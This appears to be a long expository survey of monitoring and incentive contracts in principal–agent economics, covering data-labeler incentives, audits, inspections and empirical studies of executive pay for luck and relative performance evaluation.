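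Observing less often can help an employer. The proportional effect of effort on the chance of a bad reading grows roughly as √Δ, where Δ is the time between readings, so each reading is better evidence when readings are further apart. Zhu concludes that an employer may do better to evaluate overall performance occasionally than to sample it all the time. Recording everything and checking the recordings only occasionally does not have this benefit, because the employer still ends up with all the marginal evidence.

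This result depends heavily on what the employer can commit to. If she is indifferent between reports, failing the worker only after an accident is also consistent with her interests. In *Better monitoring …Worse outcome?*, Zhu (2024) notes that better monitoring never reduces surplus in earlier models of private monitoring, which accept any such equilibrium. He excludes the lenient equilibria as implausible because, he argues, the employer would switch to the harsher rule before the worker acts. This argument is much weaker if a firm can maintain a reputation for leniency. Zhu applies this argument to the growing amount of performance data that firms collect and use at their own discretion.

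### An agent who can shape the signals

Holmstrom's agent chooses only how much effort to exert, so he cannot improve one signal without affecting the others. In *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) instead let the agent choose any joint distribution over both the results the principal values and the other measures. They have in mind a chief executive, whose job involves far more than deciding how hard to work.

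Left to himself, the agent would choose a default distribution g. Choosing f instead costs him the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ f ln(f/g), a standard measure of how different f is from g. If pay depends on the result x, he then chooses f(x) in proportion to

g(x) e^{u(t(x))}

A small increase of e in his utility after one result therefore raises that result's probability by a proportion e, relative to the others.

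Now consider what this increase does for a risk-neutral principal. It costs her f(x)e/u′ in extra pay and is worth λf(x)e through the participation constraint. It also moves probability towards x from results in general. If x is worth B(x) to her and her average profit is Π, this gains her f(x)e times B(x) − t(x) − Π. At the best contract the cost equals the benefits, so

1/u′(t(x)) = λ − Π + B(x) − t(x)

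Pay depends on the money value of the result, not on a score as in Holmstrom's wage equation. With u(t) = ln t, for example, 1/u′(t) equals t, so the agent receives a constant plus half that value.

If the contract can depend only on other measures, y, the average of B(x) given y replaces B(x). The principal uses y to estimate the result, as if she had no interest in what the agent did. The estimate is reliable because the agent's pay depends only on y, so he has no reason to change the distribution of x given y and leaves it as it was under g, although he may work hard to produce a favorable y.

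The two theories disagree about signals like the customer's praise, which lowered the agency cost in the earlier example. Suppose the employer can now contract directly on the result she values, and the worker can pursue praise separately. A bonus for praise would encourage him to collect more of it at each level of the result. She would have to compensate him for this effort and the extra risk, and would get nothing she values in return. In the model of Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, no further measure is useful once the contract can depend on the valued result.

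The theories disagree because they differ on whether the agent can change each measure separately or can only move all of them together by changing his effort. They can still agree when the agent is free to choose the distribution of results. Some agents in Xia's model have that freedom but can't affect how a result turns into a signal. The result is then a sufficient statistic, so Holmstrom's theory, like Xia's, implies that further signals are worthless once the principal can contract on the result.

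The theories also differ on how to combine several measures. Banker and Datar (1989) found that the weight on a measure should rise with its sensitivity to effort and fall with its variance. If revenue and expenses respond equally to effort but revenue has four times the variance, expenses should get four times the weight. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun give them equal weights, because a dollar of either is worth the same to the owners. The firm therefore loses nothing by basing pay on net income.

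This result depends on the Kullback–Leibler cost as well as on the agent's flexibility. Under that cost, the same small reward raises the probability of any result by the same proportion. If some combinations of results and measures were easier to change than others, the gain from rewarding them would differ, so pay would depend on each combination's responsiveness as well as its value. Sensitivity would then matter again, though in a different way from Banker and Datar's model.

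### Paying a worker to use what he knows

Hart and Holmstrom pointed out that a model in which the agent chooses a distribution of results also covers an agent who learns something about his circumstances before he acts. A plan for what to do in each circumstance produces a distribution of results, just as a single action does. The principal may want to induce a plan that she could not specify because she never learns the circumstances.

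Michael Raith's *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) studies an agent who knows more than the principal about how his actions affect her payoff. She can pay him for inputs, such as hours, or for output. Paying for inputs exposes him to less risk, but only output-based pay gives him a reason to use his knowledge for her benefit. Raith finds that the best contract generally uses both.

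Suppose a repairman visits customers who need either an easy repair, which lowers his utility by 2, or a hard one, which lowers it by 3. Both are equally common. He learns which repair a customer needs only after signing the contract, and his employer never learns it. She can record his hours perfectly but not which repair he carries out. The customer is satisfied with probability 0.8 after the right repair and 0.4 after the wrong one or none. The repairman's utility from a payment t is √t, and his outside option is worth 4.

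If the employer pays only for hours, she can give the worker a sure payment of 36, but he always does the easy repair. To make him do the hard one when the customer needs it, she has to give him 2.5 more units of utility after a success than after a failure. If she has no record of his hours, the reward for success also has to stop him from doing nothing, which raises the difference to 7.5.

| Pay depends on | Repair he does | Probability of success | Expected payment | Profit if success is worth 200 |
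|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Always the easy one | 0.6 | 36 | 84 |
| Success | The one needed | 0.8 | 51.25 | 108.75 |
| Hours and success | The one needed | 0.8 | 43.25 | 116.75 |

The employer wants him to do whichever repair the customer needs. His hours show perfectly whether he worked, but not whether he chose the right repair, so the record of successes is useful even though it is noisier. She would miss this if she thought of his action only as working or shirking. Pay based on success costs her more, even without the hours, because it is risky, but it earns her more because he fixes the right thing. If the two repairs were equally tiring, he would have no reason to prefer the wrong one, and she could go back to paying for hours alone.

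## Putting a number on a monitoring technology

An employer who can buy a better monitoring technology wants to know whether it will save her more than it costs. Kim's criterion and the zonotope order can establish at most that one technology never requires a higher payment than another, not how much it saves. If the employer knows everything about the job, she can calculate the required payment under each technology. If she knows less, she can still get a number by making an assumption about the shape of the signals or the amount of data. That number ranks every pair of technologies that satisfy the assumption, but it can be misleading for any that do not.

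### Sensitivity and the size of a prize

Suppose that the employer gives each worker's performance a mark, that marks are normally distributed, and that effort raises the average mark without changing the spread. The only thing that then matters about the marks is their sensitivity, which is the rate at which the average mark rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation:

δ = (dμ/de) / (standard deviation)

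Rescaling the marks does not change δ. The square of δ is the variance of the score fₐ/f, which determined the agency cost for a worker with square-root utility.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use sensitivity in *Spot Check Equivalence* to study workers whose employer pays them by rank. In their simplest example, two workers compete for a single prize W. Effort e costs a worker e², and the quality of the work is normally distributed with mean e and variance 1. The worker's mark equals this quality plus noise with variance σ², and σ² falls as the employer checks more of the work.

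If both workers choose effort ξ, the difference between their marks has mean zero and variance 2(σ² + 1). A worker who tries slightly harder raises his chance of winning at a rate equal to the density of this difference at zero, 1/(2√(π(σ² + 1))). He has no reason to change his effort if the prize times this rate equals his marginal cost, 2ξ. The prize therefore has to be

W = 4ξ√(π(σ² + 1))

For an effort of 1, the prize is 7.1 if the marking is perfect and 14.2 if the marking noise has a variance σ² of 3. Sensitivity is 1/√(σ² + 1), so this noise halves it from 1 to 0.5 and doubles the prize. For a worker with square-root utility and a floor that does not bind, halving the sensitivity would quadruple the agency cost. The ranking by sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the money value of an improvement depends on the contract.

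The prize must also be at least 2ξ², or the workers' expected winnings would not cover their effort. With perfect marking, this minimum matters only when ξ is above about 3.5, and better marking then saves nothing. A prize of 2ξ² is still too small, because a worker whose expected winnings just cover his effort would do better to make no effort and occasionally win by luck. Xu and colleagues do not rule this out, because they check only that small changes in effort would not make a worker better off.

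Sensitivity is a reliable guide only when marks are close to normal. If the marks had Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, their sensitivity would be the same but close contests would be more common. A little extra effort would then decide more contests, so the prize could be 20% smaller.

### How many checks a method replaces

Xu and colleagues had in mind companies that pay people to label data for machine learning. Meta, for example, is estimated to have spent more than $25 million on human judgments about which answers its Llama 2 language model should give. Such a company can spot-check a labeler by comparing some of his labels with answers it knows to be right. These known answers are expensive because an expert may have to provide them. The alternative is peer prediction, which scores a labeler by how well his answers agree with other labelers' answers.

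A sensitivity of 0.5 is hard to use when setting a budget, so the paper converts it into an equivalent share of tasks spot-checked. A marking method's spot-check equivalence is the largest share of tasks the company could spot-check without motivating labelers better than the method does. A value of 1 means the method is as good as knowing the right answer to every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random.

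In one simulation, 50 labelers worked on 500 tasks, with five labelers on each task. Each labeler was paid according to how many others he beat, and the labelers' accuracy at full effort came from a real crowdsourcing dataset. The simplest form of peer prediction, output agreement, gives a labeler a point whenever his answer matches a colleague's. When the target was 60% of full effort, output agreement did better than spot-checking 60% of the tasks, so it replaced more than 300 expert answers. If an expert charged 2 per answer, a company that would otherwise have bought those answers would save more than 600. Several more elaborate methods did slightly worse than checking half the tasks.

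A company can estimate the equivalence without known answers. It corrupts some of a labeler's answers to imitate lower effort, then divides the average fall in his mark by the standard deviation of marks. If it has known answers, it can instead use the correlation between marks and true quality. Xu and colleagues prove that if marks and quality are both normally distributed, this correlation rises with sensitivity in the limit of many labelers. In the example with two workers, the correlation equals the sensitivity.

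The resulting number applies only to the tasks, workers and target effort for which the company calculated it. It also assumes that labelers honestly report what they see. Output agreement can give them a reason to misreport, since a labeler who sees an unusual answer may expect his colleagues to give the common one. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for methods under which honest reporting is best for anyone who prefers higher marks, whatever his attitude to risk. One method turns each mark into a lottery ticket whose chance of winning rises with the mark, but the lottery adds noise and greatly reduces sensitivity. Dividing the tasks into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost sensitivity. A company that chose its method by sensitivity alone could therefore pay for effort and still get dishonest labels.

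### When data are plentiful

An employer with a lot of data can compare monitoring technologies without assuming that signals are normally distributed. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) study a risk-averse agent who chooses one action from a finite list. The principal then sees n independent signals of that action. As n grows, the required payment falls towards the first-best cost at a rate that depends on the technology.

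If signal s has probability pₛ when the agent works and qₛ when he shirks, the speed depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of shirking from work:

K = Σₛ qₛ ln(qₛ/pₛ)

If the agent has several lower-effort actions available, K is the smallest of their divergences, that of the action hardest to detect. The agency cost under the best contract shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Kn). Frick and colleagues prove that this holds for every utility function and effort cost that their assumptions allow, so the technology with the larger K always has the lower agency cost once n is large enough.

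They also prove that the principal can achieve this rate with only two levels of pay. With many signals, she can catch a shirker almost every time, so deterring him is cheap. Her remaining cost is compensating the man for the risk that he works but fails through bad luck. She should therefore set a lenient pass mark, just above the record that a shirker typically produces. K measures how quickly his risk of missing that mark despite working falls to zero as signals accumulate.

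Pay that is linear in the signals wastes much of this information because it varies with every small change in the record, even when the record leaves no real doubt that the agent worked. The variance of an average of n signals falls only in proportion to 1/n, and so does the cost of the risk. In one of the paper's examples, the first-best cost is 16.1 and each signal is normal with a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 for work or 0 for shirking. With 10 signals, the best linear contract costs 1.3 more than the first-best, and the best contract with two levels of pay costs at most 0.6 more. With 20 signals, the differences are 0.65 and at most 0.004.

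The ranking by K can be wrong when data are few. Take the supervisor, whose report is good with probability 0.8 if the worker works and 0.4 if he shirks, and the tough inspector, who passes him with probability 0.5 or 0.05. K is 0.38 for the supervisor and 0.49 for the inspector. Suppose that the worker has square-root utility, an effort cost of 2 and an outside option of 3, and that the employer can get several independent reports on the same piece of work:

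| Number of reports | Agency cost, supervisor | Agency cost, tough inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

The supervisor is cheaper for up to three reports, but the inspector is cheaper for four. The ranking reverses because the floor on pay keeps the employer from making full use of a run of bad reports from the supervisor.

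With plentiful data, K also gives an exchange rate between technologies. The comparison depends on K times the number of signals, so 100 inspections are worth about as much as 130 reports from the supervisor. An employer who is going to buy many of one or the other should choose inspections if each costs less than about 1.3 times as much as a report. But she cannot tell from K how many signals she needs before this comparison holds, since that depends on the worker's utility and effort cost, or how much money a given number of signals would save. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that convergence rates do not determine what happens at any fixed number of signals.

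The relevant number also changes if the worker's outside option is so poor that he accepts the job even at the lowest permitted pay. He then keeps a rent that depends on how often a shirker passes by luck, so both kinds of error matter to the employer. The rate becomes the Chernoff distance, the largest value of −ln Σₛ pₛˣqₛ¹⁻ˣ for x between 0 and 1. A lenient test that passes 99% of those who work and fails 80% of shirkers has a higher K than a strict test that passes 80% and fails 99% (3.2 against 1.5), but the two tests have the same Chernoff distance. If a risk-neutral worker with no savings takes a single test, the strict one is cheaper, with an expected payment of 1.01c against 1.25c.

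The case for two levels of pay depends on effort coming in distinct steps. If the worker can reduce his effort by any amount, some reductions are too small to detect however much data the employer has. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies continuous effort by people who judge the answers of language models and earn more if their agreement rate passes a threshold. With n checked judgments, the gap between the first-best and what the company can achieve shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n), so raising n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the gap by a factor of about 14. If the worker has square-root utility, the floor is slack, and he is paid so that his utility rises linearly with average performance, the same increase in n would cut the agency cost by a factor of 100, because the variance of the average falls that much. Smoothly varying pay can therefore do better than two-level pay when effort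 is continuous.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) finds the same slow rate for a company that tests annotators on questions with known answers. It also concludes that these questions should have highly certain answers and should look like ordinary questions, since annotators who recognized them could save their effort for the test.

### Choosing which results to audit

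Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné developed their utility-based ranking for audits, where two policies can have the same variance of the score. Suppose an employer sees a result and can then pay for an audit, which provides independent evidence of effort. She can audit after bad results or after good ones, at the same cost if she audits equally often.

For example, suppose that results are high or low with equal probability at the target effort, with scores of +1 and −1. An audit adds another +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the employer audits half the time:

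| Policy | Possible scores | Probabilities | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit low results | −2, 0, +1 | ¼, ¼, ½ | 1.5 |
| Audit high results | −1, 0, +2 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1.5 |

Both sets of scores average zero and have the same variance, so neither can be a mean-preserving spread of the other, and Kim's criterion does not rank them. Auditing low results produces stronger evidence of low effort, while auditing high results produces stronger evidence of high effort.

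Third-order stochastic dominance captures this difference. One distribution dominates another in the third order if, for every threshold, its average squared shortfall below the threshold is no larger. Here the scores from auditing high results dominate. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné prove that the principal prefers the dominated scores, and so audits low results, if the third derivative of the agent's inverse utility function is positive, as it is for logarithmic utility. If it is negative, she audits high results. When the agent's relative risk aversion, which measures how much he dislikes proportional risks, is constant, she audits low results if it is above one half and high results if it is below. The two policies are equally good at one half, which is the case of square-root utility.

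Without audits, the agency cost is 12.8% of the first-best cost when utility is logarithmic and the marginal effort cost is 0.5. Auditing high results reduces it to 9.4%, and auditing low results reduces it to 7.5%. The same number of audits therefore saves over 50% more when the employer audits low results. In that case, the worker's expected utility is lower with an audit than without one. When the third derivative is negative and the employer audits high results instead, his expected utility is higher with an audit.

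Third-order dominance still leaves many pairs unranked, and it does not produce a number. But to use it, the employer needs to know only the sign of one derivative, so she can decide which results to audit before measuring the worker's utility precisely. *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* extends this approach to correlated signals and to audits whose precision the employer chooses.

### When better information costs too much

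The cost of audits determines how many to buy. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné work this out for an agent with square-root utility whose marginal cost of effort is 1. Let I_X be the variance of the score from the ordinary result, I_Y the variance from an audit, M the share of results that the principal audits and K_A the cost of each audit. By the variance formula, the agency cost plus the average cost of audits is

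1/(I_X + M·I_Y) + K_A·M

Suppose that both variances are 1 and that an audit costs 0.6. Auditing everything cuts the agency cost from 1 to 0.5, so the employer would be 0.1 better off with no audits. Yet every order in the previous sections ranks the fully audited technology at least as high as the unaudited one, because it contains all the same evidence.

She does better still by auditing about 29% of results, chosen at random or by any other rule. The agency cost is then 0.77 and the audits cost 0.17, for a total of 0.95. The first few audits are worth more than later ones because she has less evidence at the start. In this example, she should audit everything if an audit costs 0.25 or less and nothing if it costs 1 or more.

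Holmstrom had pointed out in 1979 that a principal can save money by collecting an extra signal only after a bad outcome, or only at random. In both cases the signal remains informative, so it still has some value. The customer's praise from the earlier example, which is slightly more likely if the worker works, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that asking a customer costs 0.5, and that the worker again has square-root utility, an effort cost of 2 and an outside option of 3:

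| When the employer asks | Agency cost | Average cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Always | 3.70 | 0.50 | 4.20 |
| One time in five, at random | 3.94 | 0.10 | 4.04 |
| After a quarter of good reports | 3.99 | 0.10 | 4.09 |
| After every bad report | 3.73 | 0.10 | 3.83 |

Asking only after a bad report costs a fifth as much as always asking and keeps about nine tenths of the saving, so it is the only policy in the table that beats never asking.

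The timing matters here even with square-root utility, unlike in Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné's model, where the agent considers only small changes in effort and the scores from the result and the audit add up. This worker chooses between working and shirking, so the likelihood ratios multiply. A customer's opinion therefore moves the ratio much further when the ratio starts at 3, after a bad report, than when it starts at 0.5.

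A firm may collect data cheaply but spend a lot turning it into ratings. Li and Yang study a firm that already has detailed records, such as recordings of calls to a call center, and pays for software or managers to sort them into performance categories. Finer categories cost more. One version of the model measures fineness by the number of categories, and another by their entropy, which also depends on how often each category occurs.

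Whatever the cost, the best categories divide records by their likelihood ratios, so that each category covers a single range of evidence. In Li and Yang's example, the worker has square-root utility, the floor is zero and the participation constraint does not matter. One minus the likelihood ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½ if he works. With N categories, their cutoffs imply a required payment of

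(24 + 6/(N(N − 1)))c²

where c is his effort cost. A simple pass-or-fail rating requires 27c², three categories require 25c², four require 24.5c², and using the full detail of the records would still require 24c². If each additional category costs c², the firm should use three, because the third saves 2c² and the fourth saves only half of c². If an additional category costs more than 2c², pass or fail is best. Coarse ratings can therefore be a sensible economy even for a firm that could easily record everything.

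The pass mark in this example is strict, since only a third of those who work pass it. The employer already pays nothing to those who fail and leaves the worker a rent, so she wants to reward only strong evidence of work. Frick and colleagues recommend a lenient pass mark instead when data are plentiful and the worker has a good outside option.

Li and Yang find that a firm should stop rating its workers separately when categories are very expensive. Rating two workers individually as pass or fail takes four categories, one for each combination of results. A team bonus that both workers get or miss takes only two, and so does a tournament that one of them wins. The firm may therefore choose a team bonus or a tournament just to save on processing, even if no shared luck affects the workers' results.

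*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) puts a price on directly checking what the agent did. The principal pays a bonus for success but can withhold it if an inspection shows that the agent did not take the agreed action. The model does not allow her to pay more because she inspected. Otherwise, she could inspect very rarely and pay a huge sum when she found the agreed action and nothing the rest of the time, and a risk-neutral agent would work for an average payment no higher than his effort cost.

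In their example, success is worth 1 to the principal and the agent has three options:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Do the job badly | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Do the job well | 0.35 | 1 |

The principal wants the job done well, and inspecting the work costs her 0.1. Without inspections, she has to offer a bonus of 0.5 to stop the agent from doing the job badly, so her profit is 0.5. If she always inspects, a bonus of 0.35 is enough, and her profit after paying for the inspection is 0.55.

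Inspecting at random is better than either. If she inspects with probability r, the agent does the job well instead of badly only if the bonus is at least 0.5/(1 + r). The bonus must also be at least 0.35/(0.9 + 0.1r) to stop him from doing nothing and hoping to succeed by luck. The best choice is r = 1/3, where both conditions require a bonus of 0.375, and her profit is about 0.592. (Ezra and colleagues give a bonus of 0.35 and an inspection probability of 3/7, but on those terms the agent would gain slightly by doing nothing.) Moving from random inspections to constant ones would lower the bonus by 0.025 but raise the average cost of inspections by 0.067.

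## Whether real pay contracts use informative signals

Large American companies must disclose what they pay their chief executives, so researchers have tested the informativeness principle mainly on executive pay. A firm's profits and share price depend partly on the state of its industry and the stock market. Boards can observe both, so in theory they should filter out these influences and pay for what remains. Most studies find that they do so only partly.

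A board might leave an informative signal out of a contract because the signal is worth little or is costly to use. The job may also violate an assumption of the theory, for example because the executive can influence the signal. Or the executive may have enough power over the board to shape his own pay. Chaigneau and colleagues recount that Bebchuk and Fried (2004) argued for this last explanation, citing the absence of relative performance evaluation as key evidence.

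### Pay for luck

The best-known test comes from Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), who used data from 1984 to 1991. It starts from an equation that Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, also adopt:

performance = executive's actions + β × observable luck + unobservable noise

The researcher first regresses the firm's performance on measures of luck, such as industry returns. The predicted part of performance counts as luck, and the rest counts as skill, although it also includes noise. The researcher then regresses pay on both parts. If boards filter out observable luck completely, pay should respond only to the skill part.

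Bertrand and Mullainathan found that pay also rose with luck. According to Chaigneau and colleagues, the effect was strongest in poorly governed firms, which points towards executives' power as the explanation. If filtering luck out of pay had a low value or a high cost, that could explain the pattern only if such conditions happened to be more common in those firms.

The test can go wrong if the researcher measures luck better than the employer could. In the salesman example, suppose the employer estimates the state of the market from one colleague's sales. A researcher who used the same colleague's sales would find no pay for luck, but one who used the sales of ten colleagues, including the first, would find that pay rose with luck at about 22% of the rate at which it rose with skill. The employer would seem to be rewarding luck even though she had made the best use of her information.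 This is less of a problem for executives because industry returns are public, but researchers often estimate a firm's sensitivity to its industry with data that the board did not yet have.

Choi, Gipper and Shi (2020), in *Executive Pay for Luck*, repeated the test on two later decades. The last column applies the declines they report to the earlier estimates:

| Amount of luck | Increase in pay, 1997–2006 | Decline in the effect | Implied increase, 2007–2016 |
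|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of profit | $3.46 | 98% | $0.07 |
| 1% return on assets | 1.7% | 53% | 0.8% |
| 1% rise in market value | 0.37% | 48% | 0.19% |

Pay for luck almost disappeared on the first measure and fell by roughly half on the other two. Choi and colleagues associate the decline with rules that required firms to record stock options as an expense and explain their performance pay more fully. Pay for luck fell substantially among firms that adopted the new disclosures more intensively than the median firm.

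This timing again suggests that executives' power mattered, since disclosure makes it easier for shareholders to object but does not make industry returns more informative. The expensing rule is harder to interpret because it also changed the relative cost of different kinds of pay, so firms might have responded to it even if their boards had always served shareholders. Choi and colleagues warn that such rules tend to coincide with other changes in the economy, so their evidence is not necessarily causal.

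An executive who controlled his own pay would presumably keep the gains from good luck and avoid the losses from bad luck. Garvey and Milbourn (2006) reported this asymmetry in data from 1992 to 2001. Daniel and colleagues looked for it in nearly 29,000 executive-years from 1992 to 2014. They counted at least 17 choices a researcher must make and tried over 200 combinations of them. These choices include which firms belong to an industry and whether to study the level of pay or its change.

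Fewer than 3% of the estimates by Daniel and colleagues showed a statistically significant asymmetry in the executives' favor, while chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance level they used. They could reproduce the earlier finding with the usual method, but it disappeared after small changes to that method and did not hold in data from 2002 to 2014. They also found no asymmetry among poorly governed firms.

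Choi and colleagues suggest that regulation may have removed an asymmetry that once existed, but Daniel and colleagues found no asymmetry in any subperiod, which makes this explanation less likely. Their result removes one argument that executives have power over their pay, but it does not show that boards filter out luck. Pay that rises and falls equally with the industry still exposes the executive to a risk that the board could remove.

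### Firm risk and the strength of incentives

The theory also predicts weaker incentives where performance is noisier. In the linear model of Holmström and Milgrom (1987), profit equals effort plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Effort e costs the manager ke²/2, and r measures his aversion to risk. The best contract gives him this share of profit:

1/(1 + rkσ²)

If rkσ² is 1, the agent gets half of each extra dollar. If the standard deviation of the noise then doubles, the variance quadruples and his share falls to a fifth, because strong incentives would now require a larger risk premium.

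Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) tested this prediction on American executives and found that pay responded less to performance in firms whose performance varied more. Daniel and colleagues allow for this effect in their main regressions. But De Angelis and Grinstein (2019) note in *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation* that Aggarwal and Samwick found little support for relative performance evaluation in large American firms in the 1990s.

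These findings are hard to reconcile. If boards weaken incentives because risk is expensive, they should value removing some of that risk, which counts against the idea that they ignore industry returns because filtering them out is worth little. But executives' power could also explain the link between risk and incentives, since a powerful executive at a volatile firm would want his pay to depend less on its performance.

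### Dismissals after industry downturns

Boards also give incentives through the threat of dismissal. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 3,365 CEO departures from 1993 to 2009 and classified 875 as forced. They separated firm-specific performance from performance due to the industry and the market. When the industry part fell from its 90th to its 10th percentile, the probability of a forced departure doubled. Boards filtered out only part of the industry's and the market's performance, though more of the market's.

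Executives' power does not easily explain this, because a powerful executive would not choose to lose his job through bad luck. But it could help explain why underperformers survive in good times. Jenter and Kanaan consider three other kinds of explanation: boards may wrongly blame executives for downturns, executives may affect their rivals' performance, or downturns may reveal more about an executive's ability.

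Poor performance could reveal more about a chief executive's ability in a downturn than in a boom. Suppose half of all chief executives are able and half are weak. An able one falls well behind his industry with probability 0.2 in any year. A weak one falls that far behind with probability 0.3 in a boom and 0.6 in a downturn, when the job is harder. An executive who falls behind is therefore weak with probability 0.6 in a boom and 0.75 in a downturn. If the board dismisses anyone who is more than 70% likely to be weak, it will dismiss executives only in downturns.

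This board already compares the executive with his industry, but it still has a reason to consider the state of the industry. That state changes the likelihood ratio even though he cannot control it, just as the name of the lenient or strict supervisor did. The principle therefore does not imply that dismissals should be equally common in good and bad times.

Jenter and Kanaan found that industry performance had a large effect on the dismissal of executives who were doing worse than their peers and only a small effect on the dismissal of those doing better. We would expect this if downturns reveal more about executives. But a board that wrongly blamed executives for downturns might behave similarly, since it would take a worse downturn for it to dismiss an executive who was beating his peers. Jenter and Kanaan's *Internet Appendix* (2014) reports that share prices reacted no differently to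 departures in industry recessions than in booms, so investors gave no sign that they saw the extra dismissals as mistakes or improvements.

*Luck and CEO Turnover* disputes the finding itself. It concludes that boards come reasonably close to fully filtering industry returns out of share performance when deciding whether to dismiss a CEO. It also argues that relying on press reports to identify forced departures introduces systematic errors, because many departures that do not look forced have all the characteristics of a dismissal. For example, if newspapers are more willing to call a departure forced during a downturn, dismissals will seem to depend on luck more than they do.

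### Pay plans with explicit comparisons

Until late 2006, American firms did not have to disclose the full terms of their executives' contracts, so researchers usually had to infer the terms from what firms paid. De Angelis and Grinstein used the new disclosures to study 494 firms in the S&P 500 in 2007. Of those that granted performance-based awards, 34% compared the chief executive's performance with that of other firms. On average, these firms based about half the value of the awards on the comparison. Most paid according to the firm's rank among its peers, and the performance period was usually three years.

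Such comparisons have become much more common. Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* (2026) finds relative shareholder return, which compares a firm's share price gains and dividends with those of other firms, in 70.4% of long-term incentive plans for the chief executives of 500 large companies. Colucci (2025), in *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design*, gives a figure of 58% for performance share awards to S&P 500 chief executives. The two figures count different things, but by either count most large companies now use the comparison. This makes it hard to argue that comparing a firm with its peers is too expensive to administer.

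The contracts still filter out less luck than these figures suggest. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) analyzes more than 350,000 executive contracts from 2006 to 2021. The number of firms with relative performance contracts rose from under 200 in 2006 to over 550 in 2017, but only about 10% of all performance goals in the contracts were relative. Among firms with relative performance contracts in 2021, about 40% benchmarked pay only against a stock index, often a broad one such as the S&P 500, rather than against named rivals.

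Subtracting a broad index from a firm's performance may remove little of the noise. Suppose luck in the firm's performance has a variance of 4, with 1 from the market, 2 from the industry and 1 from the firm itself. Subtracting a market index reduces the variance to 3, while subtracting the average of many close rivals reduces it to 1. For an executive with square-root utility and a good outside option, the agency cost would fall by about a quarter with the index and three quarters with the rivals.

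Paying in shares also makes relative pay depend on luck again. De Angelis and Grinstein found that about two thirds of the firms that compared their performance with that of peers did so at least partly in share awards. Suppose an executive earns 10,000 shares if his firm ranks in the middle of its peer group. If his firm and all its peers lose 30% of their value, he still earns 10,000 shares, but they are worth 30% less. A study of the pay he received would therefore find pay for luck, even though a study of contracts would classify the award as relative.

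De Angelis and Grinstein argue that firms compare executives with their peers not only to filter out luck but also to keep talented executives, by promising to pay more to those who prove better than their peers. About a third of the benchmark firms were outside the executive's own broad industry, and the board also used many of the benchmark firms to set the general level of pay. In data from 1992 to 2017, relative pay was less common for founders, executives near retirement and others who were less likely to move to another firm. The filtering explanation does not obviously predict this pattern. The evidence on retention is mixed, however, because Rajgopal, Shevlin and Zamora (2006) measured the transferability of talent differently and reached the opposite conclusion.

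Paying an executive based on how he performs against close rivals may also change how his firm competes. He gains if they do badly, so he has a reason to cut prices or expand output even when this lowers his own firm's profits. In the market model of Bongioanni and colleagues, existing relative pay raises consumer surplus by about 0.1% and lowers corporate profits by about 0.1%. These effects are small partly because few contracts give much weight to close rivals. A board that expected a price war could reasonably prefer to compare the executive with a broad index, even though the index is a worse measure of his luck.

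### Reasons to reward luck

Defenders of efficient contracting argue that paying for luck can serve shareholders. Oyer (2004) points out that an executive's outside offers may rise and fall with his industry. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, other firms would pay him 12 million in a boom and 8 million in a slump, and renegotiating his contract is costly. A fixed salary would have to be 12 million to keep him in both cases. Pay tied to the industry's performance can match his outside offer in each case and costs 10 million on average. The industry's performance belongs in this contract because it indicates what he could earn elsewhere. The standard model omits this use of the signal because the agent decides only once whether to accept the contract, before any signals arrive.

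De Angelis and Grinstein think Oyer's argument fits ordinary employees better than chief executives. The argument assumes that the firm cannot tie pay directly to outside offers, but boards regularly check what similar firms pay their chief executives.

Other defenses also relax an assumption of the standard model:

- Gopalan, Milbourn and Song (2010) let the executive choose how far to expose the firm to its industry, so his pay should respond to the industry for the same reason as that of Holmström's oil executive.
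- Axelson and Baliga (2009) study contracts that the two sides can renegotiate. If the executive knows more than the board about the industry's prospects, they may disagree about what his long-term pay is worth. This can stop them from replacing it with a fixed sum, which would destroy his incentive.
- *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* considers bonuses that the firm is free to withhold. Rewarding luck can help if the firm finds it easier to keep its promises in good times.

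Another defense is Raith's argument for paying on output when the agent has private knowledge. Chaigneau and colleagues add that better information may be worth little, as when greater precision weakens the incentive from an option. They expect this mainly where incentives are already weak, as for rank-and-file workers. In their model, precision is more valuable for chief executives, who have strong incentives, which makes the failure to filter luck out of their pay harder to excuse.

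None of these arguments directly explains why pay for luck was strongest in poorly governed firms or why it fell after the disclosure rules changed. To explain the first pattern, a defender of efficient contracting would have to show that poorly governed firms also had more reason to reward luck, perhaps because their executives' outside offers followed the industry more closely.
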